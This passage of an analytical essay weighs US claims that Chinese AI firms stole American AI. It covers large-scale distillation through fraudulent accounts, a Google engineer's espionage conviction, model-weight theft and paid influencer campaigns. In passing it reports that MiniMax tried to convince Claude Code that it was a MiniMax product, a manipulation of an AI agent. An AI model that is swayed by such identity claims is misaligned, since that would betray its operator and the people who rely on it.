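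The evidence that these campaigns happened is fairly good. Helen Toner, who leads a Georgetown University center on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, wrote in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that there was "strong evidence" of Chinese distillation. The American companies compete with one another, and each examined its own records. The 2002 judgment on Iraq's biological weapons, by contrast, depended mainly on one man whom American intelligence officers had not been allowed to question.

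The advisory adds less independent support than it seems to. Some of its details match Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch to a new model within 24 hours. Readers who count the two as separate sources may be counting one source twice, as readers of the president's daily briefs on Iraq could. Other details are new. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies wrote that StepFun had pooled its employees' accounts, and that MiniMax had tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product. These probably came from the American companies too, since they and their cloud providers receive the requests, although the NSA could have collected some itself.

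### How much did distillation help?

The agencies also claimed that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. That claim is much harder to establish than the existence of the campaigns. Toner had told senators in April that public information did not show how much distillation had helped Chinese companies, and that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly.

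*Adversarial Distillation*, a June 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument that the alarm is warranted. It cites an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. For comparison, it says DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens in the stage of training where its R1 model learned to imitate good solutions. Even divided among the three companies, CNAS writes, the total would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude."

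Equal shares would be 50 billion to 133 billion tokens each, or about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, closer to one order of magnitude. But the shares were far from equal. If the exchanges were of similar length, MiniMax took roughly 120 billion to 310 billion tokens and DeepSeek only 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion. CNAS's point is therefore sound for MiniMax. DeepSeek, whose dataset CNAS used for comparison, took less from Claude than that dataset contained, at least in the campaign Anthropic detected. CNAS reasonably adds that the companies must have missed some campaigns, and DeepSeek may have taken more from other American models.

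The dates also weaken the charge against DeepSeek. The agencies called the company's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. According to SecureWorld, they listed the models DeepSeek had targeted, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of those three models existed, so their answers could have gone only into later versions. DeepSeek could have distilled some versions of GPT-4, the only listed models available in time, but the others can't explain why V3 cost so little to train.

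CNAS also argues that the companies are competent firms in a cutthroat market, so if distillation brought them no benefit, "it would be a remarkable strategic error." Team B reasoned similarly in 1976, when it found it hard to believe that the Soviets had spent so much on detecting submarines without success. But CNAS has better evidence than Team B had. Epoch AI, a research group, found that distillation improved some publicly available models on particular tests. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts," which CNAS takes to mean distillation.

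Unlike Team B, CNAS explains what it cannot measure and what measuring it would take. Finding the effect of distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on commercially useful skills. CNAS concludes that policymakers should act anyway. Its argument is a defensible case for precautions, but it doesn't support the agencies' unqualified claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.

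### From "can" to "will"

In its February post, Anthropic stated a guess as a fact and then softened it in the same paragraph. It wrote that distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" against uses such as developing biological weapons, and two sentences later that they were "unlikely to retain" those safeguards. The second version is a reasonable guess, because a company that copies a model's skills need not copy its refusals. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone with the right expertise can settle the question without secret evidence by testing whether the models refuse dangerous requests.

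CNAS goes further, writing that Chinese AI "that can replicate" the hacking abilities of the best American models "will make intrusions" by Chinese hacking groups faster and harder to detect, and put millions of Americans at direct risk. The forecast holds only if distillation can transfer those abilities. In the summer of 2026, officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The same week, British and American government testers reported that Kimi K3's hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. A later model could do better, but the test is evidence against treating the worst case as the expected one.

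Some officials who warned about AI theft also said that distillation has limits. Kratsios wrote in April that companies relying on it were building on "fragile foundations" and should have little confidence in their own models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared distillation in September to copying a classmate's homework, which can never earn a better mark than the classmate's. Officials building up a worst case would be unlikely to mention these limits. If Bessent is right, distillation can still help Chinese companies stay close behind American ones, but it cannot by itself put them ahead.

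Historians of the Iraq War could compare officials' speeches with secret estimates, but nobody outside the AI companies can yet compare their public warnings with their private assessments. OpenAI complained to Congress about distillation in a February letter. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in July that he would rather people did not distill its models but that this was "not in my top ten list of worries." He may have wanted to sound confident, and his remark does not contradict the letter, but it is a small sign that not every victim of distillation considers the danger urgent.

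Anthropic did discuss evidence that seemed to count against its position. Some observers took the quick progress of Chinese companies as a sign that American limits on selling them advanced chips were failing. Anthropic answered that the progress depended in significant part on distillation, which needs advanced chips, so the distillation campaigns were a reason to keep the limits. Slow Chinese progress would presumably also have counted in favor of the limits. This comes close to the circular arguments that Kaufmann found in the case for war with Iraq, except that Anthropic had separate evidence of distillation. It would still need to show how much of the progress distillation explains, which no one has measured.

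### What did Beijing know?

The agencies wrote that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness," but did not claim that Beijing had ordered the campaigns. According to SecureWorld, they offered no direct evidence of state direction or coordination, and presented government awareness as an inference. In American intelligence reports, "likely" officially means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies used the word in that sense, they allowed for at least a 20 percent chance that Beijing did not know.

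Awareness is also a modest charge, because any Chinese official who followed the news knew of the accusations after Anthropic's post in February 2026. The claim is important only if Beijing knew earlier or approved, and "awareness" implies neither.

China's Ministry of State Security knew about the gray market of resellers that the American agencies say the six companies used. In June it warned developers that relay services for foreign AI models could steal their accounts and watch their devices, according to The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026). The ministry may not have known that large companies were collecting training data there. It also advised developers to use authorized platforms, which would be odd advice if the government was quietly encouraging the practice.

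The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that the agencies were cautious on this point but precise about accounts and methods. Other coverage was less cautious. CyberScoop reported that Beijing had "tacitly encouraged but not directed" the practice, a stronger claim than awareness. The April memorandum had accused entities "principally based in China," but ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reported this as an accusation against China itself.

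### The engineer a jury convicted

The best-supported claim of theft concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, he had uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents to a personal account while building AI companies in China. Toner says he was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act.

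The Ding case does well on all three tests. Prosecutors had to show their evidence, the defense could attack it and offer its own, and the jurors had no stake in the outcome. The aluminum tubes claim faced none of these checks. Analysts who thought the tubes were for centrifuges could dismiss the government's nuclear experts, with no outside judge to decide between them.

The verdict covers a narrower theft than people sometimes assume. Ding took the documents in 2022 and 2023. Toner notes that much of the material concerned Google's AI chips and that there was no suggestion he took a trained model. A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the defendant meant or knew that his theft would benefit a foreign government, but not that the government asked for it.

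An essay in The Cipher Brief presents Ding's case, the theft of millions of Americans' personal records and distillation as parts of one Chinese strategy to win at AI, and predicts that his conviction "will not be the last." That may well be right, since courts see only the thieves who are caught. But the evidence for the three acts is very different, and a verdict about chip documents does not strengthen a disputed claim about distillation.

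### Copying the whole model

Theft of weights would be the most serious of these acts. Toner calls weights the companies' "crown jewels" and says protecting them is widely considered the highest priority, because a thief would get the model's abilities without the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Toner thinks getting it out of a company would be difficult but possible.

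Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised the theft of model weights in letters on September 30, 2026. Reuters noted that few cases are known. That is weak reassurance, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The Soviet biological weapons program shows that even a large program can stay secret for many years.

Toner gives three examples of thefts from the AI industry, none of which involved weights. One was Ding's. In another, a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how it develops its technology. In the third, in 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies American AI companies with training data. She attributes neither break-in to China in her testimony. The headline of the *New York Times* article she cites on OpenAI includes the words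 "Raising Fears That China Could, Too," which accurately present Chinese theft as a possibility.

The evidence of distillation counts slightly against the idea that Chinese companies already have the weights of the best American models. A company that had Claude's weights could question its own copy as often as it liked, without thousands of false accounts. DeepSeek has also said that its V4 model trails the frontier by three to six months, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. A believer in the theft can reply that Chinese intelligence might have the weights and keep them from companies, or that Chinese companies are short of chips and find it cheaper to use a model that runs on American ones. Either reply could be true, but anyone who accepts it has to explain what evidence would show that the weights were still safe. In 1958 Senator Symington faced the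 same question about missing missile tests.

A company does not need to believe that a theft has occurred to guard against one, because the loss would be so large that even an unlikely theft justifies precautions. Toner reports that a 2024 RAND study found many areas where AI companies could improve their security immediately. The claim that China has already taken the weights is different, and no public evidence supports it.

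### Ninety percent

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on AI research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. He later told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that China already had spies at both companies. Asked how certain he was, he said "90% sure," according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He also said that China could take American advances whenever it wanted.

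The reports of the interview mention no evidence for the number. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, not on detecting espionage. He may have heard something as an employee, but then his claim rests on secret evidence, and it is uncertain whether that evidence even exists. Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, called the remarks irresponsible, according to Antena 3, a Romanian news channel that summarized a *South China Morning Post* report.

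It would not take much for Coxon to be right. Suppose a company has 2,300 employees and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of passing information to China. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²³⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. Both starting numbers are invented, but the example shows how a small suspicion about each person can produce a frightening figure. That figure is a poor measure of the danger, because one informant among 2,300 employees might know nothing useful. Coxon's further claim, that China can take American advances at any time, requires someone with access to them.

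That further claim is the worst-case step, and it harms people who have done nothing wrong. Antena 3 followed the accusation with a figure from the think tank MacroPolo that researchers from China make up 38 percent of the top AI specialists working in the United States. The figure does not measure espionage. In the invented company above, someone who correctly expected a spy would still be wrong about 999 of every 1,000 people he suspected.

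Coxon may sincerely believe his estimate, since he has called for background checks and stricter security that fit it. But he offered no evidence that anyone could examine, and failing to find a spy would not prove that there were none. The Ding case makes it plausible that a Chinese company or agency would welcome an insider, but it doesn't justify going from a general suspicion to a 90 percent estimate for two particular companies.

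### One word for different acts

In April, Toner told senators at a hearing called "Stealth Stealing" that distillation "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale," because it can only supply part of a larger training process. The same day, a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation. In September, Bessent said distillation was the technical word for stealing and copying American AI models.

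The table shows how four statements changed as other people repeated them. The third comes from Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

| Subject | Original wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the campaigns | entities "principally based in China" (NSTM-4) | "China-backed actors" (Axios) |
| What Beijing did | "likely with Chinese government awareness" (advisory) | "tacitly encouraged but not directed" (CyberScoop) |
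| What the companies did | violated American companies' "terms of use" (advisory) | "trying to steal US AI models' secrets" (Defense One) |
| Chinese researchers | 38% of top AI specialists in the United States (MacroPolo) | almost 40% of staff at American AI laboratories (Antena 3) |

Each change made the claim more alarming or broader. Reporters made the changes, not officials, but officials had encouraged the third. The agencies called the campaigns "malicious," and Kratsios said in the summer that they were aimed at "stealing" American technology.

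There is some case for calling what the companies describe "theft". They say the Chinese firms lied about who they were, evaded a ban on their country and took something that had cost a great deal to produce. Toner notes that distillation might count as taking trade secrets by improper means if it lets a company recreate a competitor's training data. But a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which was why American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing. Without a lawsuit, no court has examined the logs.

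Officials who use "stolen" for both distillation and the copying of a model's weights make the evidence for distillation seem to support the much graver claim about weights. A distiller collects a model's answers and still has to build a new model from them. The owner can also cut off a distiller's access, but cannot take back stolen weights. A listener who hears that China has "stolen" an American AI model will probably imagine a copied file. The Bush administration got a similar benefit from the phrase "weapons of mass destruction," which let the fairly well-founded suspicion that Iraq had chemical weapons support the weaker one that it had a nuclear program.

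The Chinese government has rejected the accusations without addressing their details. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its Washington embassy, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. A day after its release, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that China's progress came from self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment. These denials are no easier for outsiders to check than the accusations, although the Chinese companies could help by explaining where their training data came from.

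The most developed reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It does not deny that the campaigns took place, but it objects to the word "theft," pointing out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT models without being accused of it. It adds that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors after allegedly downloading about 7 million pirated books. It also credits Chinese engineers with innovations in model design that nobody could obtain by copying answers. Toner also writes that Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that basing policy on the idea that their progress rests only on theft would be a mistake.

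Anthropic's conduct toward authors may make its complaint hypocritical, but it has no bearing on whether the complaint is true. The comparison with American universities ignores the false accounts. Fudan's essay also says that American companies distill Chinese models, citing Cursor, an American coding company that built a product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released that model's weights for others to build on, so Cursor had no need to distill it. The essay is more persuasive on how much distillation matters, which Toner and even CNAS acknowledge nobody has measured.

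### Letting someone check

The companies could make their evidence more credible without publishing their logs. In discussing other sensitive information about AI, Toner describes independent auditors who would work inside a company under a non-disclosure agreement. An auditor like this could check how Anthropic tied the 24,000 accounts to three companies and report whether the method was sound. The agencies could state how confident they are that Beijing knew and what kind of evidence they have, as American analysts must in intelligence reports.

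An auditor could also measure how often a company mistakes an ordinary customer for a distiller. These mistakes matter because the agencies advised AI companies to give suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way to know.

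## Do elite cues and interested advocates explain belief in AI theft?

Few people can inspect the logs behind the distillation claims, so most who believe that China steals American AI are trusting what others tell them, and nearly everyone telling them has something to gain. Elite cueing is therefore a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. Recent polls on China and AI did not ask about theft, and the paid campaigns that journalists have uncovered were about China's progress, chip sales and regulation.

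### What each side gains

American AI companies compete with Chinese ones that mostly give their best models away. Anyone can download these models and build on them, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, an article from 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, including in AI safety. A company that sells access to its own models would gain if governments and customers came to regard the free ones as stolen.

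An accusation of theft also exposes the accuser's weaknesses. When Anthropic announced that rivals had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, it revealed that its controls had let them in and that competitors could copy some of what it sells. This is a reason to believe that the campaigns happened, though not to accept the company's view of the consequences. Some people who warn about distillation also acknowledge its limits. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a recorded discussion, one participant praised OpenAI for exposing distillation but said that distillation "keeps you behind." The speaker worried that models are improving so fast that even one six to nine months behind the best could soon be dangerous.

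Officials can use the accusation to justify policies they already favor. Michael Kratsios, who wrote the April memorandum on distillation, used to be a managing director at Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Scale's chief executive ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War." But Trump has a reason to play the problem down, because he likes to say that America is winning. "We are leading China, and all others," he posted in September, as quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). The intelligence agencies published their advisory 17 days before he received Xi Jinping in Washington. The timing was awkward because he wanted agreements, though it may have helped him bargain.

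Think tanks gain influence when Washington takes up their subject, which tempts them to state their findings more strongly. The June CNAS paper concedes that nobody can measure how much distillation helped. But in a September newsletter, CNAS (2026) introduced the paper by describing distillation as a way "to make gains at an otherwise impossible speed and scale."

A think tank's funding is a poor guide to its conclusions. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic, funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown center that Helen Toner leads. In her Senate testimony, Toner nevertheless cast doubt on distillation as the main reason for Chinese progress. Transformer discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder.

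Chip sellers have the opposite interest from most of the accusers. Nvidia, which supplies the processors that most AI companies want, has called export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Both companies say they want America to win, so a company's business is a better guide to which policy it supports than to whether it talks about a race.

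The claim that China copies American AI also helps the case of people who want to slow AI development. Their opponents say that China will overtake America if America slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* replies that Chinese companies' progress depends partly on following American work. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to follow.

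Jacob Coxon's claim that China can take any American advance supports a similar policy more directly, because a lead that a rival can steal is hardly worth racing for. Both arguments are stronger the more China depends on American work, so campaigners for a slowdown have a reason to believe that it depends a great deal. But ChinaTalk's seven-month figure includes reading published research and using methods that American companies have already proved efficient, so it is not a measure of theft.

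In Friedman's theory, public debate is most balanced when organized groups stand on both sides. Rich companies disagree about chip sales, but few American groups would gain much from showing that the theft claims are exaggerated. Nvidia can argue for selling chips without disputing the evidence from logs. Companies that build products on Chinese models, as Cursor did, have more reason to dispute the claims. AI companies, officials who want a harder line on China and campaigners for a slowdown can all use the claims, for different purposes. If Friedman is right, exaggerated claims of AI theft would meet little organized resistance.

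### An argument for almost any policy

Politicians and companies were warning about Chinese AI years before anyone accused DeepSeek of distillation. Transformer dates the fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project," a crash program to build AI as capable as a person. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

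Technology companies and investors have also cited competition with China when arguing for other policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI." OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, including in its requests for more data centers and looser copyright rules on training data. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

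This history shows that the warning is useful and that people have used it opportunistically, but not that it is false. Transformer grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Its main criticism is the narrower one that Americans may be projecting their own goals onto Beijing, because China's leading AI policy document, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. That would be the mistake Team B called mirror-imaging.

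Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes much further and calls the "China threat" a "performative manipulation" by technology executives and officials. Its evidence is that the AI industry is unpopular and needs a justification. That establishes a motive, but it doesn't show that the claimed threat is false.

### Paid messengers

The best-documented paid attempt to shape opinion on this subject is the multimillion-dollar advertising campaign that Build American AI, a nonprofit, began in late 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes the nonprofit as an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that wants the federal government, not the states, to regulate AI. The fund's backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense software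 company Palantir.

In May 2026 *Wired* reported that the nonprofit was behind a campaign that paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the campaign encouraged them to promote American AI and to discuss how Chinese progress could endanger Americans' jobs, data privacy and national security. Another arm of the same network ran a campaign advertisement for a Texas Republican that praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China." The advertisement never explicitly mentioned artificial intelligence, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

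Chinese state media took up the *Wired* story within weeks. People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented it as proof that America "hypes" a Chinese AI threat. The Chinese government wants readers to dismiss all such warnings, and a paid campaign by one American group gives it a good example, but the campaign doesn't show who did or didn't send prompts to Claude.

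Some influencers apparently took money to argue for selling Nvidia chips to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation published by an AI safety watchdog, found more than 80 influencers who had "likely" been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Many of the articles defended Nvidia's sales to China or attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke." The investigation traced shortened links through a tracking address used by Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company. This is good evidence that Urban Legend organized the posts, but it doesn't show who paid for most of them. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

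The word "likely" soon disappeared, so critics of threat inflation can evidently drop a qualification as easily as the people they criticize. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* stated near the top that industry groups had "paid them all," and only later said that there was no conclusive link between Nvidia and the campaigns.

None of these reports measures whether the posts changed anyone's mind. CSET's *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction* (2026) raises the same problem about Chinese propaganda. OpenAI had linked Chinese influence operations to messages against American data centers, and in November voters favored restricting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. CSET points out that this does not prove the operations influenced the vote, since people also worry about electricity prices, water and noise.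 The same caution applies to claims about Build American AI's influence.

### What Americans told pollsters

The table shows how opinion on AI and China divided by party in two 2026 surveys. The first three rows come from Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults. The last comes from the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), a May YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters.

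| View | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is more advanced in AI | 36% | 30% | 43% |
| The United States is more advanced in AI | 12% | 17% | 9% |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 43% | 54% | 34% |
| Ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China | 58% | 67% | 50% |

None of the questions was about whether China steals American AI. The closest came from American Compass, a think tank that campaigns for a ban on chip exports. It asked people who opposed at least some exports to choose the best argument for restrictions. One option was that China welcomes American companies, steals their technology and then pushes them out, but more people chose the argument that AI is dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government. The option about stealing referred to companies that do business in China, not to distillation or stolen weights.

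The chip question tests cueing on a related subject. Trump's administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, yet two-thirds of Republicans wanted to ban all sales. Either they had not heard about his decision or they did not follow it. The question's wording may have increased support for a ban, because it described America as "far ahead of China" in chips, but it also gave an argument for each side.

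Voters also resisted a cue on regulation. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have all argued that strict rules could make America lose its lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if that meant losing the lead to China. More Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for the trade-off question, so the size of the majority is unclear. People who accept the trade-off in a survey may also reject it when a competitor actually pulls ahead.

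Partisan leaders cannot fully explain hostility to China either. In January 2026, 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32 percent of younger Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ views of the U.S.-China relationship differ sharply by age* (2026). Both groups have the same leaders. Zaller's model could still account for the difference if older Republicans follow political news more closely, but the survey result alone cannot show whether they do.

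A survey experiment like Guisinger and Saunders's could directly test whether elite cues affect belief in AI theft. Researchers would show respondents the same description of the distillation campaigns, attributed at random to Anthropic, the White House, a Democratic senator or an independent auditor. Guisinger and Saunders's results suggest that the messenger's party would matter little, since the parties have not divided over this issue.

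### A new missile gap?

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment" (Liu and Widder, 2026, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*). Critics have since extended the comparison to the missile gap, the false alarm that followed Sputnik. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they say that pacing American AI development would let China win the race. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's joint AI center, made the missile gap comparison earlier.

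The missile gap is a poor comparison for the present state of the AI race, because outsiders can check officials' claims that China is close behind. Nobody could count Soviet missiles in 1960, but anyone can now test a Chinese model. 80,000 Hours says that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The rankings change quickly, however. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

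The missile gap comparison works better for forecasts. Whether China would overtake a slower America depends partly on computing power, and estimates of the American advantage differ widely. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one, while 80,000 Hours says roughly 16 to one. Parrack argues that the side with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so America can slow down without being overtaken. He also considers how this could fail, for instance if China pooled its computing power or export controls broke down. His conclusion depends on assumptions, as the missile forecasts did, and people can confidently call a forecast another "missile gap" only after checking it against evidence, as satellite images made possible for the missile forecasts.

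There is a closer parallel in public opinion. Three times as many Americans think China is ahead in AI as think America is, although American models lead. Many people made the same mistake in 1960, when they thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

Even if Vagle is right, his argument doesn't settle whether theft occurred. A country can distill another's models and remain well behind. Heavy copying would even suggest that it was behind, since companies copy models that are better than their own. Doubting that China is about to win is therefore no reason to doubt the 24,000 accounts.

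### The allegations at Nvidia

In the autumn of 2026, news reports said that a suspected Chinese intelligence operative had targeted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. According to 80,000 Hours, Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American intelligence reportedly believes to be a Chinese spy. It cites a *New York Times* report that officials believed her recruiters wanted information and possibly sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. China denied the espionage allegations. Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised company secrets. Huang then resigned.

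The day before the main reports of his resignation, CSET argued that evidence of an attempted intelligence operation is not evidence of stolen technology. Spying, chip smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct can overlap, but each requires its own proof and its own remedy. The resignation does not change this, because an executive can lose his job over a relationship without having passed on any secrets. If the woman's task was to encourage chip sales, success would have meant a purchase rather than a theft.

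People on several sides found the story useful. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* called it an "opportunity for Trump opponents," who could use it against his chip policy. 80,000 Hours, which argues that China depends on American chips, wrote that the news "shows just how much China wants" them. That conclusion is plausible on other grounds, but 80,000 Hours treats an unresolved allegation as confirmation of it.

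CSET adds that the political usefulness of an allegation does not establish that anyone "fabricated, orchestrated, or deliberately timed" it. The first reports appeared before the November elections and the controversy grew afterward. That sequence may deserve investigation, but it does not show who spread the story or why. Likewise, Anthropic's interest in limiting chip sales and the campaigners' interest in a slowdown are reasons to examine their claims more closely, but do not establish that the claims were fabricated. In General Clay's case there was evidence beyond motive, because he admitted that his superiors had asked him for the warning. Nothing comparable has come to light about the claims of AI theft.
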